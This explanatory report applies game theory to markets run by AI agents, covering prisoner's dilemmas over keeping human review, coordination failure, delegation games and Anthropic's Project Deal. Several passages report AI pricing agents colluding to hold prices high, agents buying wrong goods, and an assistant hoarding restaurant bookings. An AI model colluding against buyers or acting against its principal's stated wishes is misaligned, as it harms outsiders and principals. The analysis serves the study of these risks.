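# Game theory for economies of AI agents: which models capture coordination failure, and what they predict

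## What an economy of AI agents is, and the game theory needed to study it

An AI agent is a software system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as finding a product and paying for it, with little supervision. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. In an economy of AI agents, these systems handle much of the buying, selling, bargaining and price-setting that people and firms used to do themselves. How well each agent does depends on what others do, such as the seller's agent, a rival buyer's agent, or the agent that sets a competitor's prices. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent choices. Economists have long used it to explain why individually sensible decisions sometimes produce a result nobody wanted.

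### Agents in today's markets

In November 2026 reporters gave Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched in September, $200 to buy presents for five invented relatives. According to Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), the agent asked about the recipients, suggested gifts, waited for approval and placed the orders. It bought five items within the budget, but failed 11 times when finalising purchases. Retailers' defences against bots stopped some of the orders, and Amazon blocks the agent entirely.

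ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began rolling out on 13 November 2026 to a limited group of paying US users, handles the payment step. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases under standing rules on spending, product categories and time periods, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

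Agents still account for a small share of commerce. They bought about $20 million of goods over the busiest shopping week of the year, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). That figure covers orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). Link carries only part of Stripe's agent purchases, so the true share is somewhat higher. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Automation is further along in selling. Algorithms already drive pricing on digital platforms, according to Hadfield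 and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), though most of those programs are much simpler than an agent like Muse.

Whether an economy is "dominated by AI agents" depends on the loss of human oversight as much as on the agents' share of activity. If a person confirmed every purchase with a fingerprint, people would still be making the decisions. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage, a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with one another at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight and create value independently of human labour. A person who reviews each deal can refuse a bad one, but nobody can review thousands of decisions in an instant.

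### Cheaper trade, or distorted trade

Economists have two main expectations of such an economy. The hopeful one goes back to Ronald Coase, whose 1937 work made the costs of using a market central to economics. Someone has to learn the prices, negotiate the terms, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do these jobs at very low marginal cost.

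They argue that a buyer's agent can compare every offer, whereas a person gives up after a few. Demand would then move towards better or cheaper goods, and sellers would see more clearly what buyers want and have more reason to invest in that than in persuasion. Firms that profit from confusion, for instance by selling phone contracts that do not fit the customer's usage, would lose that income. They also argue that an agent can open negotiations months earlier than a person and hold out longer, because waiting takes up a person's time but uses only an agent's computing power.

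The limit of this process is the exchange economy that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu described in 1954. In that economy, no trader is large enough to move prices, trade has no frictions, and the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Shahidi and colleagues do not claim that markets will reach that outcome. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Sellers made their offers hard to compare, and where products differ, easier search can even raise prices because buyers find the one that suits them best. Job markets may work worse because of software that each applicant has good reason to use. Once software made applying very easy, applicants sent far more applications. Many firms now report receiving several times as many as in earlier years,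 which makes it harder to pick the right person.

Hadfield and Koh start from the same benchmark and agree that agents push markets towards it, but they worry about the instructions agents receive. People can't specify in advance what they would want in every case, just as a contract can't cover every contingency, so an agent acts on incomplete knowledge of what its principal wants. This produces two distortions. At given prices, the principal ends up with a worse bundle of goods, as if the principal had made a mistake. And if many agents err, their errors can shift demand until prices no longer reflect what people want.

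Examples of the first distortion are already easy to find. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports that Visa tested 22 AI models as shoppers and that they failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought something that did not meet the customer's stated requirements, so more than a fifth of all runs ended in a wrong purchase.

The second distortion takes more than frequent mistakes. Hadfield and Koh rule it out when markets are so large that each consumer barely affects prices, and when the agents' errors average out to zero and are independent of one another. A great deal rests on independence, as a small calculation with made-up numbers brings out. Let each of n agents misjudge what a product is worth to its principal by an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The average error over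 all agents then has the variance

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

With σ = $10 and 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of the average error is 10 cents if errors are independent (ρ = 0). If ρ = 0.25, it is about $5, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. Errors would be correlated if millions of agents ran on a handful of models, or if one third party found a way to manipulate many of them. The Visa figures do not show whether errors are correlated, since agents can fail often without failing in the same direction. Reuters found one suggestive case. Given a $60 limit for athletic shoes, Muse at first offered only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas sell plenty of shoes below that price. If an agent had the same bias with all its users, averaging would not cancel it out.

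Small errors by agents can matter too. In a model by Liang (2025), which Hadfield and Koh discuss, AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of possible partners but represent their principals slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on enough characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by using the stand-ins. But Dai and Koh (2024) found that agents' mistaken choices can also change demand so that sellers charge less, which can leave consumers better off overall despite the mistakes.

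### A game in one table

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that AI agents can come into conflict when their principals' interests diverge, even if each agent does exactly what its own principal wants.

In this example, two firms, A and B, use AI agents to deal with customers. Each can keep human review of what its agents do, or drop it. Review costs money and slows sales, so a firm that drops it alone takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers from the other, and both suffer from unchecked mistakes. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

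| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A drops review** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The firms are the *players*, keeping and dropping review are their *strategies*, and the numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how good an outcome is for a player. If B keeps review, A gets 4 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Dropping review is therefore a *dominant strategy* for A, meaning that it is better whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both drop review and get 2 each, although they would have had 4 each if both had kept it. A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. A social dilemma is any game in which each player's own incentive leads to an outcome worse for all.

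The cell in which both drop review is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Let u_A be A's payoff. A pair of strategies (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every strategy a that A could choose, and if the matching condition holds for B. We can find the equilibria of a small table by checking each cell. If both firms keep review, either gains 1 by dropping it. If only one keeps it, that firm gains 2 by dropping it too. The cell in which both drop review is therefore the only equilibrium in the table.

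A game can have a Nash equilibrium without any dominant strategy. If the lone dropper's payoff falls from 5 to 3, a firm does best to keep review if the other keeps it (4 against 3) and to drop it if the other drops it (2 against 0). Both firms keeping review and both dropping it are then equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Because changing one payoff can change the kind of problem the firms face, the payoffs deserve at least as much scrutiny as the solution. Hadfield and Koh warn that although AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising, so the payoffs an analyst writes down may not be the ones an agent pursues.

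The original game is driven by an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that the chooser does not count. If B drops review while A keeps it, B gains 1 (from 4 to 5) and A loses 4 (from 4 to 0), but B counts only its own gain.

Firms usually meet more than once, and that can change the answer. In a *repeated game* the players face the same table round after round and can react to what happened before. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, and from then on drops it for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping review for ever is worth

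4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

Dropping review now yields 5 in this round and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping review is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/3. A firm with δ = 1/2 keeps review because that is worth 8, while dropping it is worth 7. A firm with δ = 1/4 drops review because keeping it is worth only about 5.3, compared with about 5.7 for dropping it.

The threat works only if each firm can see what the other did. It also fails if both know which round is the last. In that round, neither firm can threaten to punish the other later, so both drop review. Because they expect this, they also drop it in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Even with patient firms and no last round, dropping review every time remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

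### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. To test it, the researchers had two versions of GPT-3.5 make way for an emergency vehicle. They had trained one on US driving rules, which call for moving to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which call for moving to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it. GPT-3.5 is an older model, but more capable models can also have incompatible habits like those that caused these failures.

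*Conflict* arises when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others. The two firms that drop review are in conflict in this sense, even though they aren't fighting. Hammond and colleagues give the everyday example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. This helps the user, but if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table. Miscoordination and conflict are both *coordination failures* in the broad sense, meaning that the players' separate choices lead to an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached together.

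*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation at the expense of somebody else. The review table also describes two sellers if "keep review" becomes "hold the price high" and "drop review" becomes "undercut", with the same payoffs. The buyers make no choice in this game, so they are outsiders to it. In this example, they lose 6 when both sellers hold the price high and nothing when both undercut. If the sellers' agents settle on the high price, each seller gets 4 instead of 2, but the total for everyone, buyers included, falls from 4 to 2. An analyst who counted only the players' payoffs would judge the high price to be the better outcome. The threat that protected human review in the repeated game protects the high price just as well.

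Better AI is unlikely to help equally with miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They think greater capability may make outcomes worse in cases of conflict and collusion, because the agents' own objectives there differ from what people want.

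## Describing the situation and choosing the kind of model

Lowering one payoff from 5 to 3 gave the review game a second equilibrium, so an analyst who describes a market loosely can end up solving a game that doesn't match it, even if the solution is correct. In the textbook chapter *The Rules of the Game*, Rasmusen (2005) builds every game from players, actions, payoffs and information, and then writes down the order of events.

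### Players, actions, payoffs and information

The players are those whose decisions the model has to explain. Rasmusen keeps their number as small as the problem allows. He treats passive customers, who respond to a price without trying to influence anyone, as part of the environment rather than as players. In a market of AI agents, these customers are often the outsiders who bear the harm, so they need a separate entry under payoffs.

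Suppose thousands of shops set prices through agents built on the same model. To predict what instructions the shops will give their agents, we treat the shops as the players. Once the instructions are given, the agents are the players. The company that provides the model also becomes a player if it steers all the copies towards a common aim.

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse this last case. Providers advise large populations of clients who meet at random, and each provider maximises the total payoff of its own clients. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors −4 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −5. Clients who chose for themselves would all defect and get −4. Now let one provider advise 90% of the clients in both roles, and a rival the other 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet one another,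 so it tells them to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet those cooperators, so it tells them to defect. The averages are

large provider: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3
small provider: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

Everyone does better than −4, and the small provider's clients do best. The effect disappears if each provider advises only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers. A single provider that advised both firms in the review table and added up their payoffs would tell both to keep review, for a total of 8. For the same reason, it would tell two rival sellers to keep their prices high.

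Treating copies of a model as one player assumes that someone steers them jointly. Shaki and colleagues present joint steering as a possible future, since today's models mostly aim to help each user separately. Copies that each help their own user are separate players, even if they all make the same mistakes.

The principal and the agent take different actions. A shop writes a prompt, and its agent sets a price each day. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats the prompt as the shop's choice of a *strategy*, a complete rule for what to charge after any history of past prices. The rule stays fixed once the agent starts, so the shop can't respond to a rival's price cut unless the rule already covers it. Small differences in wording may amount to different strategies. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments with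 two prompts. One stressed avoiding anything that undermines profitability, and the other mentioned exploration, aggressive pricing and the extra sales a lower price can bring. The experimenters claimed that such innocuous-looking language can substantially change market outcomes.

Payoffs are often the hardest part, as Rasmusen warns, and a market of agents may need three sets of them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a delegation game as a triple (S, u, û). S contains the combinations of strategies open to the agents, u gives the agents' payoffs, and û gives the principals' payoffs from the same choices. The definition does not include outsiders, but the analyst can add a function e to record the effects on them. The analyst finds the equilibrium from u, because the agents make the moves, and judges it by û and e.

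Sourbut and colleagues use an example with two self-driving cars to distinguish problems of cooperation from problems of control. Each car chooses between a motorway, worth 6, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the seafront. The motorway is the dominant strategy, so both cars take it and get 3 each, although they would have averaged 4 by taking different roads. This is a problem of cooperation. If a car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the sea view, that is a problem of control.

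Solving the control problem doesn't prevent coordination failure. Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose an arbitrarily large amount in a game's only equilibrium even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly. In the review table, for example, if the payoff for both keeping review rises from 4 to 1,000 and the lone dropper's rises from 5 to 1,001, both firms still drop review and get 2 each.

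The description also has to state who knows what, who moves when, and whether the players meet again. In Rasmusen's example, a dry cleaner considers opening in a town that already has one. The newcomer can expect to earn $82,000 if the incumbent keeps its price high and to lose $118,000 if the incumbent cuts it. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects to lose $18,000 and stays out. But the incumbent sets its price after seeing the entry, and it would lose $68,000 with a low price and earn $82,000 with a high one. It will therefore keep the price high, so the newcomer should enter. An AI agent can make the newcomer's mistake if it forecasts a rival's price from past averages without considering the rival's incentives.

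Repeated meetings matter even when players can't recognise each other. In the model of Shaki and colleagues, clients never learn which provider advised their opponents. Over many rounds, the providers can still sustain approximately any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

### The questions that pick the model

When two players have the same two options and the same payoffs, two comparisons determine the kind of game. Let R be each firm's payoff if both keep review, and P each firm's payoff if both drop it. If only one firm drops review, let T be its payoff and S the payoff of the firm that keeps it. A firm's best reply is found by comparing T with R if its rival keeps review, and P with S if its rival drops it.

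| Game | R | T | S | P | Test | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | T > R, P > S and R > P | Both drop review |
| Coordination game | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | R > T and P > S | Both keep it, or both drop it |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | T > R and S > P | One keeps it, the other drops it |

The payoffs in the second row would fit firms that gain from review mainly when both do it, for instance because their agents can then trust each other's records. Each firm wants to match the other's choice. Both prefer the equilibrium with review, but dropping review is safer for a firm that is unsure what its rival will do. Economists therefore call the equilibrium without review risk-dominant.

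In a game of chicken, each firm would like to be the only one without review, but the worst outcome for both is when neither has it. The payoffs could take this form if customers tolerate one careless firm but leave the market when there are two. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a starker case in which two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, and one of them has to back up.

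Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which the firms choose at random. If the rival keeps review with probability q, keeping it yields 4q + 2(1 − q) and dropping it yields 5q. These are equal at q = 2/3, so each firm drops review a third of the time, and both drop it one time in nine. Each firm's expected payoff is about 3.3, less than the 4 that each would get if both kept review.

Rasmusen regards a model with several equilibria as underspecified. The analyst can either admit that the theory doesn't yield a single prediction or add detail to the description. In chicken, the missing detail is often the order of play. If A moves first and B sees A's move, A drops review and B keeps it.

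The test for a social dilemma is the same with many players, but it is easier to misapply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions to check: there are several independent decision-makers, each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage at others' expense, seeking the advantage is a dominant strategy, everyone would be better off if all chose restraint, and nobody can enforce restraint.

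The paper is a preliminary draft written with AI assistance, and it gets one of its cases wrong. It lists bank runs as meeting all five conditions, arguing that a depositor gains by withdrawing if others might withdraw. But a depositor has no reason to run if everyone else leaves their money in, so withdrawing is not a dominant strategy. A bank run is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which depositors leave their money in and one in which they all withdraw it. Reassurance can therefore prevent a run, but it won't restrain a player whose best choice is the harmful one whatever others do.

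The comparisons above describe a single meeting with a fixed set of players. Other features of the situation call for other models.

| Question | Model if the answer is yes | Prediction that people might not want |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harmful choice best whatever others do? | Social dilemma | All make it, though all would gain if nobody did |
| Is there more than one equilibrium? | Coordination game, or chicken if players do best by choosing differently | Players settle on the worse equilibrium, or clash because each expects the other to give way |
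| Is there a prize for being first? | Race game | Players give up safety for speed |
| Do the players meet repeatedly? | Repeated game | Sellers' agents keep prices high without an agreement |
| Does success lead to copying? | Selection model | The agents that spread are those that multiply fastest, whether or not they serve people |
| Do principals choose what their agents want? | Delegation game | Principals give agents aims that differ from their own, and may all lose by it |

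Several answers can be yes at once. Two pricing agents may face a prisoner's dilemma on any one day and a repeated game over a year. It makes sense to start with the simplest model and add a feature only if it could change the prediction.

### When principals choose what their agents want

A principal who can shape an agent's aims can influence a bargain before the agents meet. Schelling wrote about human negotiators, but his example carries over easily to AI agents. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer sends an agent with authority to pay at most $16,000, and nobody can change that instruction in time. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the agent gets it for that price because it can't offer more.

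The seller has to see the limit and know that it is real. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both sides would have preferred one. Bargaining between agents with fixed limits is thus a form of chicken, in which a stubborn agent wins unless the other is stubborn too, and then both lose the deal. Schelling's second method is to send somebody whose incentives differ from the principal's. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

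Designers could in principle set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than an employer can change a human agent's. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and then the agents bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom in which these choices destroy the gains from trade.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyzed a game of this kind in which the owners of two firms hire managers. The owners care only about profit. They reward each manager according to α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue, and each manager knows the other's contract. If α is below 1, the manager ignores part of the production cost, which has the same effect as a bonus for every unit sold.

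Suppose each unit sells for 30 − Q more than it costs, where Q = q₁ + q₂ is the two firms' total output. If the owners choose output themselves, owner 1 maximises q₁(30 − q₁ − q₂), which gives q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2. Owner 2 does likewise, so each produces 10 units and earns 10 on each, for a profit of 100.

Now let managers choose, with bonuses of s₁ and s₂ per unit. Manager 1 maximises q₁(30 + s₁ − q₁ − q₂). Solving this together with manager 2's problem gives

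q₁ = (30 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3, and a margin of (30 − s₁ − s₂)/3 on each unit.

A bonus of 3 for manager 1 raises firm 1's output by 2 and lowers firm 2's by 1. Owner 1 wants the second effect, which occurs because manager 2 knows that manager 1 will sell aggressively and so cuts back. The bonus costs the owner nothing extra, because the owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to match. Owner 1's profit, q₁ times the margin, is highest at s₁ = (30 − s₂)/4. Owner 2 reasons the same way, so both choose a bonus of 6. Each firm then produces 12 units, earns only 6 on each and makes a profit of 72.

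| | Owner 2 gives no bonus | Owner 2 gives a bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 gives no bonus** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **Owner 1 gives a bonus of 6** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for the owners. *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini) calls the dilemma typical of research on managerial delegation, but finds that it can disappear if managers bargain with owners over their contracts. AI agents do not normally negotiate their own objectives, so principals who use them may not be able to escape the dilemma this way.

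When total output Q rises from 20 to 24, the owners together lose 56, but the buyers gain 88. The buyers' gain is the increase in Q²/2, from 200 to 288, which measures how much more they would have been willing to pay than they do pay. As with the two sellers' high price, whether the outcome is a failure depends on whether the buyers count, so the analyst has to say whose loss matters before calling it one.

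If firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, the result reverses. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then pay managers to hold sales back, because a firm that commits to a high price encourages its rival to raise its own. Prices rise, both owners gain and buyers lose. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes competition in quantities fiercer and competition in prices more collusive.

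That contrast may depend on limits to the contracts owners can write. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough power over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether firms compete in prices or quantities. In their model, each manager's objective combines their own firm's profit with the rival's. Fershtman and Judd had excluded such contracts, partly because rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal. A one-sentence prompt could give an AI agent the same kind of objective.

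The distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows. In the example, the bonus falls from 6 with two sellers to about 2.7 with ten and 0.3 with a hundred. An owner also gains nothing by distorting a manager's incentives unless the rival manager reacts to them. Fershtman and Judd think managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. But firms usually keep their agents' prompts private, so applying the model to AI agents assumes that rival agents can infer each other's aims from behaviour, or that the firms publish them.

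Real agents may also depart from the aims their principals set. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*) found that language models in simulated markets where firms choose quantities produced less than the Nash equilibrium amount, which raised prices. Delegation theory predicts that firms produce more when owners delegate the decision than when profit-maximising owners make it themselves. The experiment doesn't refute this prediction, because no owner first chose the agents' aims. But an analyst who inferred low prices from the agents' instructions alone could be wrong even about the direction of the effect on prices.

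Committing to decisions in advance can also help a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports experiments in which people delegated their decisions to agents with limited autonomy. Delegating worked as a commitment because nobody could change course during the game. In one set of experiments, the gains were very unequal and most participants said they would rather play the game themselves. Other studies in the review suggest that delegation can make people more selfish and more willing to cheat.

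### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare test with real goods. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and an agent with a $100 budget then negotiated for that employee without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

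Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

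The people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and Anthropic cautions that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

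The results complicate delegation models because the participants' instructions made little difference. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Hard bargainers sold their goods for about $6 more, but mostly because they had initially asked for more. Schelling's argument may explain part of this, since the other side has no reason to concede because of an instruction it presumably couldn't see. Anthropic notes that other researchers did find that prompting had an effect.

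The choice of model mattered most in this market, and that choice can also be treated as a game. Suppose the stronger model cost $1 more per deal. A person who upgraded alone would gain about $1.50 at the other side's expense. If both upgraded, their price advantages would nearly cancel ($2.68 against $2.45), and together they would be $2 worse off. Considering price alone, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Two facts from the experiment complicate this. Opus users completed about two more deals each, which may have created value for both sides, and people who don't notice that they are losing have no obvious reason to upgrade.

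## Coordination games: several stable outcomes, some of them bad

In the coordination version of the review game, each firm gets 5 if both keep human review of their agents and 2 if both drop it. A firm that drops review alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. If both firms drop review, they do so because each is unsure whether the other will keep it.

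### How much trust the better outcome needs

Suppose firm A thinks that B will keep review with probability q. Keeping review is then worth 5q to A, and dropping it is worth 4q + 2(1 − q). Keeping it is at least as good when q ≥ 2/3. If A thinks B has a 60% chance of keeping review, A drops it, although A would prefer both to keep it. In the notation of the previous section, the threshold is

q\* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

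A firm loses P − S by keeping review when its rival drops it, and R − T by dropping review when its rival keeps it. In a symmetric game with two players, the better outcome is *risk-dominant* if q\* is below 1/2, and the worse one is risk-dominant if q\* is above 1/2. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced this criterion in 1988. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets q at 1/2, picks the risk-dominant choice.

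The threshold can be very high. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents working on a joint task can each make a query at a cost of 0.10 or rely on local information. After subtracting that cost, each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. An agent should therefore query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will. If the cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by not querying whatever its partner does, even though both would gain if both queried. Once the cost reaches 0.30, they no longer gain by both querying.

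Cautious agents need even more assurance. In the repeated stag hunt described in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the more risk-averse learning agents settled on the safe outcome, with a team return of about 20, while the less risk-averse ones reached about 60. But when a partner behaved erratically, the less risk-averse agents' returns fell sharply, while the more risk-averse agents' returns hardly changed. A principal who wants a reliable agent therefore has a reason to choose a cautious one, but if all principals do so, they get about a third of what they could have had. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) similarly proves that, in large populations, sufficiently risk-averse learners end up at the safe equilibrium in the long run and sufficiently risk-seeking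 ones at the efficient equilibrium.

### Why large groups settle for less

Now suppose ten firms play, and review benefits them only if all ten keep it. A firm that keeps review gets 5 if the other nine do too, and 0 otherwise. A firm that drops it gets 4 if the other nine keep it, and 2 otherwise. Keeping review is again a best choice only if the chance that the other nine all keep it is at least 2/3. If the firms decide independently and each keeps review with probability p, that means p⁹ ≥ 2/3, or p ≥ 0.956.

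| Number of firms | Trust needed in each of the others | Chance that all the others keep review if each does so with probability 0.95 | Best choice in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 95% | Keep |
| 4 | 0.874 | 86% | Keep |
| 10 | 0.956 | 63% | Drop |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.6% | Drop |

A level of reliability that is more than enough for two firms is therefore too low for ten. This calculation assumes that the firms decide independently. If the other nine firms' decisions came from one model and always matched, a firm would need to trust that shared decision with probability 2/3, as if it had a single rival.

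*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports how group size affected coordination among people. In each round of its minimum-effort game, players chose a number from 1 to 7. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Any number that all players choose is an equilibrium, because a player who moves away from it alone loses 10 cents per step in either direction. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30, and if all choose 1, each earns $0.70. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number soon fell to 1, whereas most pairs that stayed together across rounds reached 7.

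Language models have had similar trouble coordinating. In the four-player stag hunt of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), each agent gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting the stag when anyone else does not. Hunting the stag makes sense if an agent believes each of the others is at least 67% likely to do the same. With only one partner, 30% would be enough. According to *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of agents from four different model families never coordinated on the stag when they couldn't communicate. In another setting, with coalitions of agents, the cooperation rate was 52% without communication and 100% with it.

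Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, identified two features that such games share. The first is positive spillovers, where more effort by one player raises the others' payoffs. The second is *strategic complementarity*, where more effort by one player also raises the level of effort that is best for the others. A symmetric game needs complementarity to have more than one symmetric equilibrium, and positive spillovers make the equilibria with more effort better for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma has positive spillovers, but a rival's restraint doesn't make restraint a firm's best choice, so the game has only one equilibrium.

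Small persistent shocks, such as occasional mistakes, can also select the risk-dominant outcome in the long run, as Kandori and colleagues showed in 1993 (recounted in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, 2026). Suppose 30 firms meet in random pairs, with the payoffs of the two-firm game. If all keep review, about 10 must drop it by mistake at the same time before dropping it becomes the best choice for the rest. To restore review, about 20 must keep it by mistake at the same time. If errors are rare and independent, restoring review is far less likely than losing it, but even ten simultaneous errors are so rare that losing it might take longer than any market lasts. Firms that run the same model could lose it in a day, because one faulty update would produce all ten mistakes together. Agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, a weakness that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues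 call "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

### When agents do better by choosing differently

In other situations agents need to avoid one another. The economist Brian Arthur named the classic case after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that was worth visiting only when it wasn't too crowded. It is a *congestion game*, in which an option becomes less attractive as more players choose it.

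Suppose ten agents can each request a slot on a server with room for five. An agent that requests a slot gains 1 if at most five agents do so and loses 1 if more do. An agent that holds back gets 0. Any outcome in which exactly five agents request slots is an equilibrium. There are 252 of these, and each agent prefers the ones in which it gets a slot, so the game resembles chicken with many players.

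Agents that can't agree on who goes first can each flip a coin. The chance of overload is then the chance that six or more of the ten request a slot:

(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 38%.

This is also an equilibrium. When an agent requests a slot, there is a 50% chance that at most four of the other nine do too, so requesting is worth 0 on average, the same as holding back. Taking turns would give each agent an average of 0.5 per round, so agents that decide by independent coin flips lose the whole gain from the server.

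Ten copies that all make the same draw do worse. Half the time all ten request a slot and overload the server, and the other half they leave it empty. The gap widens as the number of agents grows. If 1,000 independent agents share 500 slots and each requests one with probability 0.45, they overload the server in fewer than one round in a thousand. Copies that share one draw overload it in 45% of rounds, with twice as many requests as slots each time. Copies of the same program avoid this problem if each draws its own random numbers.

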